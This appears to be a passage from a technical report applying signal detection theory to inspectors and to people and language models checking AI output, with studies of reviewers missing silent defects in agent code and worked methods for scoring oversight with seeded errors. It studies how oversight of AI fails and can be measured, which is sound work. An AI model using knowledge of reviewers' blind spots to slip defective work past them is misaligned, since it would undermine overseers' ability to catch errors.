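Suppose the inspector with a slope of 0.6 starts with a false-alarm rate of 15 percent, a hit rate of 92 percent and a d′ of 2.41. Defects become rarer, and the false-alarm rate falls to 2 percent. If the inspector's sensitivity had not changed, the hit rate would be 78 percent. If it is 64 percent instead, sensitivity has fallen, and d_a has dropped from 2.43 to 1.93. Someone looking only at d′ would usually conclude that only the threshold had moved, because d′ is still 2.41. The inspector now misses 36 of every 100 defects, 14 of them because of the lost sensitivity.

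The largest body of evidence on rare targets comes from *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), which combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People searched for targets that were either rare (1 to 30 percent of trials) or fairly common (40 to 60 percent). They used a stricter criterion when targets were rare, by 1.80 standard deviations, and the difference was larger when they received feedback after every trial. The difference in d′ was only 0.13 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). Caruso and colleagues conclude that rarity changes the criterion without consistently changing sensitivity.

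The first half of that conclusion is secure, even though fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The second half depends on the slope. If slopes in these tasks were typically near 0.6, constant sensitivity should have produced a noticeably higher d′ for rare targets, but the estimated d′ was slightly lower. Either most of the slopes were near 1 or people lost some sensitivity when targets were rare, and the combined d′ values are not enough to tell which. Sterchi and colleagues cite several baggage experiments in which d′ rose as targets became rarer, some in which it did not change significantly, and one in which it fell.

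Baker and Schuck's reanalysis of Harris's inspectors, which also relied on d′, is open to the same doubt.

### Defects nobody looked at

Search failures affect d′ and c even though they are not decisions about evidence. In *Confidence in incomplete visual search*, people found fewer targets as the area they had to search grew, but their false-alarm rate stayed level. The standard formulas give a lower d′ and a higher c for this pattern, although people may have been just as good at recognising targets and just as willing to report them.

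Suppose an inspector has a hit rate of 84 percent and a false-alarm rate of 16 percent on items examined fully, but overlooks the relevant spot on a quarter of the defective ones. Those items look the same to the inspector as good ones, so only 16 percent of them are rejected. The overall hit rate falls to 67 percent, d′ falls from 1.99 to 1.43, and c rises from 0 to 0.28. Telling the inspector to be less cautious would recover few of the overlooked defects, and training in what defects look like would not help. The inspector needs more time or a more systematic way of searching.

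Overlooked defects can also lower the slope. If this inspector tightened the threshold until the false-alarm rate was 2 percent, the line between the two points would have a slope of about 0.75, even though both curves are equally wide. Some of the low slope in baggage inspection could therefore come from incomplete search. The eye-tracking results cannot show how much, because the screeners reported 90 percent of the known items under the second instruction but looked directly at about 74 percent, so they must have found some without a recorded look.

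How long inspectors search may also change with the defect rate. Caruso and colleagues describe a model with two thresholds, one for how much evidence a person needs before reporting a target and another for how long the person searches before giving up. An inspector who expects few defects may stop searching sooner, and the extra misses would look partly like lost sensitivity.

Experimenters can separate these causes by varying how obvious the defects are and plotting the rejection rate against severity. A stricter threshold shifts the curve towards more severe defects, and a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep. If the inspector is not looking or not attending, the top of the curve drops because even unmistakable defects are missed. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* applied this method to 356 people who watched for pairs of marks that were too far apart. Over time, people became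 stricter and had more lapses of attention, but the analysis gave decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. It also traced an apparent loss in an earlier study to a badly specified model.

### Too few false alarms

When an inspector becomes stricter, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate should both fall. But many good inspectors make almost no false alarms, so their false-alarm rate has no room to fall visibly and the record shows only a drop in hits. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, argue that a stricter threshold then cannot be told apart from a loss of sensitivity (a lower d′).

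For example, an inspector with a true d′ of 3 checks 100 defective and 100 good items in the morning and the same numbers in the afternoon. The threshold rises over the day, so the true false-alarm rate falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent and the hit rate from 75 to 50 percent. If neither session happens to produce a false alarm, the false-alarm rate after Hautus's correction is 0.5 percent both times, and d′ appears to fall from 3.25 to 2.58 even though the inspector's ability has not changed.

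This problem is central to a dispute about the vigilance decrement, the decline in how many signals people detect late in a long watch. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and others found that sensitivity declined in most of the 138 experimental conditions it covered. According to *The vigilance decrement*, Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that such declines in modern tasks could be threshold shifts mistaken for losses of sensitivity. In their experiment, people watched a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, some of the other words named animals without four legs, which tempted people into more false alarms. This group seemed to lose sensitivity when Thomson and colleagues scored every word, but scoring only the targets and the tempting words showed that the threshold had moved and sensitivity had not changed.

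Fraulini (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, objected that these analyses do not capture how changes in sensitivity and bias can appear in signal detection theory. *The vigilance decrement* agrees that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the older literature. This criticism is fair against any claim that sensitivity never declines, but it does not solve the problem with a study that recorded hardly any false alarms.

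More recent work avoids part of the problem by requiring an answer to every item. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether each image in a stream was short or long in duration, so a failure to respond no longer counted as a "short" judgement. Over time c rose significantly, by about 0.07 per unit of time in the analysis, while d′ fell by a non-significant 0.02. People also failed to respond more often, but this did not cause the change in c. The result favours a threshold shift if the slope is near 1. At a slope of 0.6, constant sensitivity would have raised d′ by about 0.03 per unit of time, so a level d′ would mean that sensitivity had fallen.

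Using d_a does not solve the problem of rare false alarms, because it assumes the line stays straight. In *Imagery*, a reanalysis of an older detection experiment, the plots were fairly straight at false-alarm rates above 2 percent but strongly curved between 0.5 and 2 percent. In 1970, Swets and Kristofferson advised researchers to aim for false-alarm rates above 2 percent and to use fainter signals. A firm can do something similar with a test batch that includes many borderline good items.

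### Which index for which data

Sterchi and colleagues recommend starting with the hit and false-alarm rates. If the hit rate rises and the false-alarm rate falls, the inspector's decisions have become more accurate, whatever the slope. Analysts need an index mainly when both rates move in the same direction.

When each condition has only one pair of hit and false-alarm rates, one suggestion for X-ray inspection is to calculate d_a twice, with slopes of 0.5 and 1. For the inspector whose hit rate fell from 92 to 64 percent, d_a stays at 2.41 with a slope of 1 but falls from 2.40 to 1.76 with a slope of 0.5. Because the results disagree, we can't tell from these rates alone whether the inspector lost sensitivity. If d_a had clearly fallen with both slopes, the choice of slope would not have affected the conclusion.

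| Data | What to calculate |
|---|---|
| One pair of rates per condition, slope unknown | d_a with slopes of 0.5 and 1; accept a change in sensitivity only if both show it |
| One pair of rates, with a slope near 1 established for the same task | d′ and c |
| Confidence ratings or several thresholds, with points close to a straight line | The slope, then d_a |
| Many confidence ratings, with points that do not form a line | The area under the curve, from the joined points |
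| Almost no false alarms | Hits and false alarms as counts; more good items, or harder ones, before any estimate of sensitivity |
| Large or cluttered items | The index that suits the rates, plus the share of unmistakable defects missed |

Calculating the area by joining points with straight lines gives too low an estimate when there are few points, because the lines cut off part of the area under the bowed curve. Comparisons between inspectors should therefore use the same rating scale and similar numbers of items.

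Firms and researchers should also keep the four original counts for each inspector and condition so that others can check the choice of index later, as Embrey did for the cable inspectors.

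## Experiments on people checking AI output

A person checking AI output does much the same job as an inspector on a production line. A defect is an output with an error that matters, so rejecting a wrong output is a hit and rejecting a correct one is a false alarm. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how well people do this, but some recorded only the errors people caught, as many factories did.

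### Correctness and origin

Judging whether work is correct is a different task from judging whether a machine made it. Signal detection theory applies to both, but the "signal" is an error in the first and machine origin in the second. Both people and AI can write accurate or inaccurate summaries, so skill at one task may not help with the other. Reviewers of AI output usually know where it came from.

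Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested how well 32 intelligence analysts employed by the US government could tell real photographs from AI-generated images. Each analyst judged 40 images before and 40 after a 30-minute training session that covered telltale flaws such as malformed hands and waxy textures. The analysts' d′ rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003). Their c fell by 0.12, towards calling images AI-generated, but this change was not significant (p = 0.230). The training seems to have improved discrimination, though with so few analysts a modest shift in the threshold could easily have gone undetected.

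The d′ result is more reliable than the paper's headline gain of 9 percentage points in accuracy. Half of the analysts saw image set A before the training and set B after it, and the other half saw the sets in the opposite order. One group improved by about 1 point and the other by about 10. The headline figure is the difference between these improvements, which reflects how much easier one set was than the other. Their average, about 5.5 points, is a better estimate of the training's effect. Kamali and colleagues averaged over both orders when they calculated d′, so the d′ result avoids this problem. It does not show whether the analysts would notice a false statement in an AI-written report.

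### Supervising a programming agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how people judge correctness. Thirty-six people each used an AI agent to write six short Python functions. Participants had to run automatic checks before handing in their work, and they knew that the checks covered only basic functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect. In the remaining two, it failed the checks, and a comment explained why. In one task with a silent defect, the code was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

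Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results (39 percent). The rate ranged from 8 percent for one function to 75 percent for another. Participants readily noticed the visible failures, which is unsurprising because they could not move on until the checks passed.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was right. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they submitted code with a silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

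In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants went beyond the compulsory checks, for example by running an example or asking the agent to look over its code. But these efforts were often too general to reveal the defect. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants never produced evidence that could have exposed it. In five they produced such evidence but misread it, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. These failures look much more like incomplete search than reluctance to reject. However, the breakdown relies on observable actions, and some participants may have read the faulty line and judged it acceptable.

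Dissanayake and colleagues report a hit rate of 39 percent, but they do not report how often participants rejected or needlessly changed correct code, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Reviewers with very different sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) could have the same hit rate. If participants had rejected 5 percent of the correct code, d′ would be about 1.4 and c about 0.96. If they had rejected 30 percent, d′ would be about 0.26 and c about 0.40.

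The missing rate also makes it hard to interpret how participants responded to evidence that the agent made mistakes. After three tasks they saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This second comparison is fragile because the 11 cases came from only six people. People who had just seen the agent fail may have lowered their threshold for rejecting its code or searched more thoroughly. Over all the tasks, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure.

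*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer for its user. With the existing display, which listed the agent's steps, people missed small errors with large consequences. A new display, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Accuracy combines the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, so this result alone doesn't show whether the new display changed anyone's threshold for reporting an error.

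### Programmers and teachers

An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a program's result doesn't meet a stated condition. Programmers can use AI-written assertions to check other code if they can tell whether the assertions are correct. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested whether 86 Python programmers could make this judgment. Each programmer judged up to ten assertions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older language models, with a balance of correct and incorrect ones.

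This study provides both rates. The programmers rejected 49.0 percent of the incorrect assertions and 26.1 percent of the correct ones:

d′ = z(0.490) − z(0.261) = −0.03 + 0.64 = 0.62 (before rounding the two terms)

c = −(−0.03 − 0.64) / 2 = 0.33

The programmers were somewhat reluctant to reject assertions, but their main problem was that they could hardly tell correct ones from incorrect ones. With the same d′ and a neutral threshold, they would have caught 62 percent of the incorrect assertions and wrongly rejected 38 percent of the correct ones. Their overall accuracy would have risen only from 61 to 62 percent. Telling them to be more suspicious would therefore help only if missed errors were worse than false alarms. The slope of their ROC curve is unknown, but if it were 0.5, their estimated sensitivity would be even lower, with a d_a of 0.37.

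The averages also hide large differences between functions. For a function that finds the elements common to two lists, programmers rejected the incorrect assertion 10 percent of the time and the correct one 8 percent of the time. For a function about matching parentheses, they rejected both assertions about 82 percent of the time. A single c of 0.33 describes neither case. Kaufman and colleagues singled these functions out because the results were extreme, and only about 14 people judged each version. Still, the programmers seem to have reacted to something other than correctness.

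The programmers' confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 whether they were right or wrong. They took an average of 123 seconds when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. People in the agent study also spent longer on the defects they fixed (10.8 minutes, against 5.8 for those they missed), although part of that time must have gone into the repair. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that experience predicted accuracy. In the agent study, advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the agent's silent defects and beginners fixed 17 percent, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

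People did better when they had already formed their own opinion of the work. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos on ten aspects of quality, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The analysis compared 26 of these altered scores with 80 that were about right.

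The participants caught 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the good scores, which gives a d′ of 1.13 and a c of 0.72. Their agreement ratings gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.77. Assuming equal variances, that corresponds to a d′ of about 1.05, which is close to the first estimate.

This d′ is probably higher than the participants would achieve in ordinary use, because they could compare the AI's scores with their own earlier ones, and the analysis left out unclear planted errors and six unaltered scores that were more than a point off. Their reluctance to object may have been reasonable. About a quarter of the scores in the analysis were wrong, so if misses and false alarms were equally bad, the best c for a d′ of 1.13 would be about 1.0.

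### Accepting and rejecting advice

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use the labels the other way round, counting accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. Their analysis covers more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, spotting faked videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. In each task, an AI system offered an answer and the person made the final choice.

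The hit and false-alarm rates come only from cases where the person's own judgement differed from the AI's. In some datasets, Berger and colleagues had to estimate this by comparing people who saw the advice with people who did not. When the person and the AI disagreed, people adopted the AI's answer 34 percent of the time when it was right and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong.

| | Accepting correct advice as the hit | Rejecting wrong advice as the hit |
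|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 34% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 66% |
| d′ | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| c | 0.63 | −0.63 |

The right-hand column uses the inspection convention. Its hit rate is 1 minus the original false-alarm rate, and its false-alarm rate is 1 minus the original hit rate. Because the normal curve is symmetrical, z(1 − p) equals −z(p), so the new d′ is −z(0.20) + z(0.34), the same as before. The criterion c depends on the sum of the two z-scores, and both have changed sign, so c changes sign too. A positive c in the paper, meaning reluctance to accept advice, becomes a negative c, meaning readiness to reject it.

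The choice of cases largely explains why these people look far more willing to reject AI output than the programmers and the teachers. The rates above leave out cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake, which give the person no reason to object.

A rough calculation can include the cases where people initially agreed with the AI. The AI was wrong in 23 of every 100 cases, and people initially disagreed with it in 13 of those. It was right in the other 77, and people initially disagreed in 21 of those. If people always keep an answer that the AI shares, as Berger and colleagues assume in their model, they reject about 10 of the 23 wrong answers and 14 of the 77 correct ones. The hit rate is then 45 percent and the false-alarm rate 18 percent.

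| Task | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing silent defects in an agent's code | 39% | Not reported | – | – |
| Judging AI-written assertions | 49% | 26% | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Checking AI scores for videos | 44% | 10% | 1.13 | 0.72 |
| Taking AI advice, initial disagreements only | 80% | 66% | 0.43 | −0.63 |
| Taking AI advice, all cases (estimated) | 45% | 18% | 0.8 | 0.5 |

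The same people appear eager to reject in one row and reluctant in the other, so a reviewer's c means little unless you know which outputs it was calculated from. All of these figures pool people with different thresholds, which tends to lower d′.

Berger and colleagues compared giving people AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI decide independently and a second person, who has seen neither answer, settles any disagreement. The independent procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. They attribute this advantage partly to people's inability to tell good advice from bad and partly to their unwillingness to take advice.

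The combined rates suggest that unwillingness to go against the AI mattered more. The second person went against the AI in 47 percent of the disagreements where it was wrong and 29 percent of those where it was right. That gives a d′ of 0.48, only slightly above the 0.43 of people who received advice, but a c of 0.31, compared with their −0.63. The AI was right in about 62 percent of disagreements, so siding with it more often was bound to improve accuracy. With a much less accurate AI, the same bias would have reduced accuracy.

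### Language models as overseers

AI systems now also check other AI systems' work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the d′ and c of five language models doing this. In each of 19 tasks, the models judged whether a recommended restaurant met all of a customer's requirements. Wrong recommendations broke one requirement, and the evidence always included a review that revealed the problem. The experimenters kept the recommendation and evidence the same but varied the accompanying explanation of how the recommending system had reached its answer.

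Without an account, the models rejected 39 percent of the correct recommendations and 99 percent of the wrong ones. With a detailed account of each step, they rejected 60 percent of the correct recommendations and all of the wrong ones. Their sensitivity (d′) went from 2.42 to 2.66 and their response bias (c) from −0.94 to −1.59, so the account mainly made them more likely to reject recommendations in general.

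The second d′ is less reliable because it comes from a perfect hit rate that had to be corrected, which makes its value depend on the number of judgements. There were 285 of each kind, and five times as many would have given a d′ of about 3.1 at the same rates. The hit rates show that the account did not stop the models from catching these errors, but not whether it would stop them from catching errors that were harder to find.

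The size of the increase in false alarms also varied greatly between models. Under the most elaborate account, which stated that the system had verified the requirements, one model's false-alarm rate rose from 58 to 96 percent. The rates for two versions of Anthropic's Claude rose only from 22 to 30 percent and from 26 to 37 percent. Part of the problem was that the models could not match each review to its restaurant. Labelling the reviews reduced false alarms considerably, but three of the models still rejected correct recommendations more often as the accounts became more detailed.

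Only models judged these restaurant tasks, and people may respond differently. The models received a few short reviews and could process all of them. A busy person might read the account instead of the evidence and take its claims as proof that someone had already checked. That would lower the hit rate, which hardly changed for the models. Rejecting an output also usually creates work for a person, while a model only has to return a different word.

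The programmers' results give some reason to expect a difference. Kaufman and colleagues added explanatory comments to most of the assertions and left the rest without any. The comments didn't improve accuracy overall. People were less accurate with comments that omitted one of the assertion's conditions than with complete comments, but more confident than with no comment. These results don't show which way a detailed account would move a human reviewer's threshold, because the comments described the assertion and not the steps behind it.

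### Changing the error rate or the payoffs

Industrial inspectors usually become more reluctant to reject items when defects are rare. Researchers have hardly tested whether people who review AI output do the same. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. In this randomised experiment, 2,784 online workers each checked ten greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers presented the figures as an AI's answers but had prepared them by hand.

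The first three figures were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then saw the same seven figures, four wrong and three correct. Beck and colleagues measured misses and false alarms on these seven and found no meaningful difference between the groups.

This is weak evidence that reviewers ignore the error rate. Three figures gave the workers little experience of the system, and they apparently received no feedback, so those who missed the wrong figures could not know the system was unreliable. Embrey's students also adjusted much less without feedback, even though they knew the rate was low.

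The researchers also offered half of the workers a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate tenth. The bonus, which tested whether people would try harder, had no meaningful effect. The threshold formula does not predict an effect, because a reward for accuracy raises the stakes of misses and false alarms equally and leaves the best threshold unchanged.

Another part of the experiment did change the payoffs in a way that should move the threshold. Half of the workers had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. This adds a cost in effort, e, to every rejection, whether or not the rejection is justified. The payoff part of the best beta becomes:

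[V(correct acceptance) + C(false alarm) + e] / [V(hit) + C(miss) − e]

If all four payoffs are worth 1 and e is 0.2, this ratio rises from 1 to 1.22, so the reviewer should become more reluctant to reject. The workers did become more reluctant, rejecting fewer wrong figures and also fewer correct ones. The effect was small, but it is the clearest sign in these studies that payoffs can shift the threshold of someone checking AI output.

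Attitudes to AI had a similar effect. About 1,200 of the workers had answered a survey a week earlier, and those with a more negative view of AI caught more of the wrong figures but also rejected more of the correct ones. Because they were more accurate overall, Beck and colleagues conclude that sceptics make better reviewers. But four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so the accuracy score favoured anyone who rejected figures readily.

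Suppose two reviewers both have a d′ of 1, but the sceptic has a c of −0.25 and the enthusiast has a c of 0.25. On a set like this one, the sceptic would be right 70 percent of the time and the enthusiast 67 percent. If only 10 percent of the figures were wrong, those rates would be 62 percent for the sceptic and 76 percent for the enthusiast. The sceptic would still catch more errors, and might be the better choice if missed errors were serious.

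Some of the workers' mistakes had little to do with the threshold. They caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits but only 31 percent of those that required understanding the reporting rules. In one table the AI's figure was correct, but only 21 percent of workers recognized this, because doing so required knowing two accounting methods. The others needed to learn a rule, as did the hook inspector who rejected harmless blemishes.

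Other experiments changed the stakes or the number of errors but did not measure response bias. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people relied less on AI advice and answered more accurately when money was at stake, but the results do not separate rejections of wrong advice from rejections of correct advice. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) varied how many errors people saw an AI make and measured how much they would then bid to use it. A bid measures how useful someone expects the tool to be, not how much evidence they need before rejecting one of its answers.

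The planted errors in these studies were in code, video scores and emissions figures. The results may not apply to AI-written clinical notes or translations, where the reviewer may have to notice that something is missing.

The share of wrong outputs was also high in all of these tasks: half of the assertions, four of the seven scored emissions figures, and the agent's code in four of its six tasks. Reviewers of a more reliable system would see errors less often, and might catch a smaller share of them. If 5 percent of the assertions were wrong, and the programmers made only 21 percent of the ideal change in ln(beta), as Embrey's students did without feedback, their c would rise from 0.33 to about 1.34 at the same d′ of 0.62. They would then catch 15 percent of the incorrect assertions instead of 49 percent. Nobody has yet measured whether reviewers shift their criterion this far.

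## How to score human reviewers of machine-generated work

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue that such oversight depends on people reliably detecting errors, such as inaccurate or unfair outputs. They propose using signal detection theory to study what helps or hinders people in doing this. They define sensitivity as how well people can detect errors, and response bias as the tendency to report an error given some perceived evidence of one.

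They group the influences on sensitivity and response bias into features of the task, the system and the person. The group an influence belongs to does not determine which quantity it changes. Among Beck's workers, for example, knowledge of accounting rules and attitudes to AI were both features of the person, but the first was related to sensitivity and the second to response bias.

Companies could also try to demonstrate effective oversight without measuring sensitivity or response bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a checklist on which an auditor confirms that the system has a stop button and that the overseer knows about the tendency to trust AI too much. The paper contrasts this with an empirical test in which overseers monitor a system for a set time while someone records whether they catch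 its errors. The checklist is cheap, but an overseer could satisfy it and still miss most errors. The test costs more and needs people who know how to run experiments.

The test also has to count false alarms. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, lists detecting and overriding erroneous outputs as example measures of effective oversight, but a reviewer who rejected every output would get a perfect score on both.

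### Reliance and discrimination

Research on AI advice usually calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance this way, 20 of them with novices, and found little agreement on the measures. In inspection terms, over-reliance is a miss and under-reliance is a false alarm. A reviewer with a low d′ makes many mistakes of both kinds, so they appear to trust the AI both too much and too little.

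Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, avoid this contradiction. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and compare it with the reliance of a rational decision-maker who makes the best use of the evidence in each case. They separate the payoff a person loses by following the AI too often or too rarely (reliance loss) from the payoff lost by following it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss). They express both losses as shares of the extra payoff a rational decision-maker could gain compared with always following the person or always following the AI, whichever is better on average.

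Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 cases. The AI is right in 60 and the person in 40, and each correct final answer earns one point. Always following the AI would earn 60 points and choosing correctly every time would earn 100, a difference of 40 points. The person follows the AI in 70 cases, 48 of them correctly, and is right in 18 of the other 30, for a total of 66 points. Someone who also followed the AI in 70 cases, but included all 60 where it was right, would earn 90. The reliance loss is the difference between 100 and 90, which is 10 of the 40 points, or 25 percent. The discrimination loss is the difference between 90 and 66, which is 24 points, or 60 percent.

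This person rejects 45 percent of the AI's wrong answers and 20 percent of its correct ones, which gives a d′ of 0.72 and a c of 0.48. The person over-relies on the AI by Guo and colleagues' definition, because the ideal is to follow it in 60 cases. But at a d′ of 0.72, the best c is 0.57, which means following the AI in about 73 cases. Following it in only 60 cases with the same d′ would lower the person's score from 66 to about 65.

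The two accounts differ because the rational decision-maker in this example always knows who is right, while the threshold formula takes the reviewer's sensitivity as given. The threshold formula is better for deciding what a firm should tell a particular reviewer now. Discrimination loss is more useful for judging how much the firm could gain from better tools or training.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. People followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their payoff very little, as we would expect from a payoff curve that is flat around the best threshold. Most of their loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because people over-relied on the AI.

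Accuracy alone would not have separated these losses. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly argues that two AI tool designs can produce equal accuracy while leading people to demand different amounts of evidence.

### The unit of review and the meaning of an error

Scoring a reviewer requires a unit that the reviewer either accepts or rejects. The unit could be a letter for a tool that drafts letters, or a proposed code change for a programming agent. If an agent asks for permission before acting, each approval request can also be a unit.

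The unit must also let the firm count the good items. A reviewer who marks mistakes anywhere in a 30-page report has no fixed number of chances to make a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate has no denominator. The firm can solve this by dividing the report into claims or paragraphs.

Outputs of very different lengths are hard to compare. If a reviewer has a 2 percent chance of wrongly objecting to each correct claim, independently of the others, the false-alarm rate is 2 percent for clean outputs with one claim and 33 percent for those with 20. The faulty and clean outputs in a test should therefore be about equally long.

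*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report, from systemic oversight, such as a designer watching for a gradual decline in a system's performance. Hit and false-alarm rates suit real-time oversight best. In systemic oversight, each judgment might cover a month of outputs, and few firms would have enough months with known faults to estimate a hit rate.

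The firm also has to decide which errors are serious enough for a reviewer to reject the output. A misspelt word may not matter in an internal note, but a misspelt drug name may be serious. The firm should write its decision down before the review starts, because a manager who decides afterwards can turn a false alarm into a hit, or a hit into a false alarm.

### Seeded errors and re-checked samples

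One way to find out which outputs are wrong is to re-check samples of what the reviewer accepted and rejected, as the glassworks did. This method uses real errors but finds few misses when errors are rare. Suppose 5 percent of outputs contain an error, and a reviewer rejects 70 percent of these and 10 percent of the good ones. Of 1,000 outputs, the reviewer accepts 870, including 15 with errors. Re-checking 200 of the accepted outputs would uncover only three or four misses.

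Seeding, which means placing known errors among real outputs, avoids this problem because the firm knows where those errors are. Chen and colleagues used a version of this method to test their AI overseers, pairing each correct recommendation with one that broke a single requirement. A firm could prepare similar pairs and show each reviewer only one output from each pair, so that reviewers could not recognise the seeded outputs by their style or subject. The firm must also remove any seeded errors that reviewers miss before anyone uses the outputs.

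A reviewer can reject a flawed recommendation without having found the seeded error. Chen and colleagues therefore counted "right-reason" hits, in which the overseer named the requirement that the recommendation broke. These made up 98 percent of the catches. Overseers' reasons also help explain false alarms. When the evidence had no labels, overseers said in about 60 percent of false alarms that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described.

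The firm should report right-reason hits (faulty outputs rejected for the correct reason) alongside the ordinary hit rate. If it required a correct reason for a hit but counted every rejection of a clean output as a false alarm, it would score faulty and clean outputs by different rules, and d′ would be too low.

The clean outputs need checking as well. Suppose a firm assumes that 160 outputs are clean when 8 of them contain real errors. A reviewer who catches 70 percent of errors and rejects 10 percent of good outputs would reject about 21 of the 160, not 16. The measured false-alarm rate would be 13 percent, and d′ would appear to be 1.65 instead of 1.81. An expert can find most of the mislabeled outputs by re-checking only the "clean" ones that reviewers rejected.

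### Scoring two reviewers

Suppose reviewers P and Q each check 200 outputs, 40 with a seeded error and 160 that an expert found clean.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors rejected, of 40 | 28 | 36 |
| Clean outputs rejected, of 160 | 16 | 64 |
| Hit rate | 70% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 40% |
| d′ | 1.81 | 1.53 |
| c | 0.38 | −0.51 |
| beta | 1.98 | 0.45 |

For P, z(0.70) = 0.524 and z(0.10) = −1.282. Their difference is 1.81, and their sum divided by −2 is 0.38. Q's figures come from z(0.90) = 1.282 and z(0.40) = −0.253.

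A manager who counted only the errors caught would prefer Q. One who looked at overall accuracy would prefer P, who was right on 86 percent of the outputs to Q's 66 percent. The indices suggest that they differ mainly in their thresholds, because P is reluctant to reject outputs while Q rejects them readily.

### How certain the scores are

Both values of d′ come from samples, and a different 200 outputs would have given different values. Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, gives the usual approximation for the size of this error, which Gourevitch and Galanter published in 1967:

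standard error of d′ = √[ H(1 − H) / (N₁ × φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (N₂ × φ(z(F))²) ]

N₁ is the number of outputs with errors, N₂ is the number of clean outputs, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve at the point in brackets. Each numerator divided by its N is the sampling variance of a proportion. Dividing by φ² converts that into the variance of a z-score, and the two variances add because the outputs with errors and the clean outputs are separate samples.

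For P, φ(0.524) is 0.348 and φ(1.282) is 0.175. The term for the seeded errors is 0.21/(40 × 0.348²), or 0.043, and the term for the clean outputs is 0.09/(160 × 0.175²), or 0.018. The standard error is the square root of their sum, 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.29 for Q. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 1.3 to 2.3 for P and from 1.0 to 2.1 for Q.

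The two values of d′ differ by 0.27, with a standard error of √(0.25² + 0.29²), or 0.38, so there is no good evidence that P is more sensitive than Q. The evidence that their thresholds differ is much stronger. Because c is half of a sum of the same two z-scores, its standard error is half that of d′, or 0.12 for P and 0.14 for Q. The two values of c differ by 0.89, almost five times the standard error of the difference.

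A difference of 0.27 in d′ would reach the usual level of significance only with seven to eight times as many items, or about 300 seeded errors and 1,200 clean outputs for each reviewer. Even then, if 0.27 were the true difference, a test would detect it only about half the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would require about 15 times the original number of items. Most firms will be able to identify reviewers with very different thresholds, or a reviewer whose d′ is far below everyone else's, but they won't be able to rank a team of similar people by sensitivity.

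If the slope of the ROC curve is unknown, having P and Q review more items would not settle which of them is more sensitive. P has the higher sensitivity if the slope is 1, but Q does if the slope is 0.5, where d_a is 1.47 for P and 1.78 for Q. The firm could estimate the slope by asking reviewers to rate their confidence in each decision.

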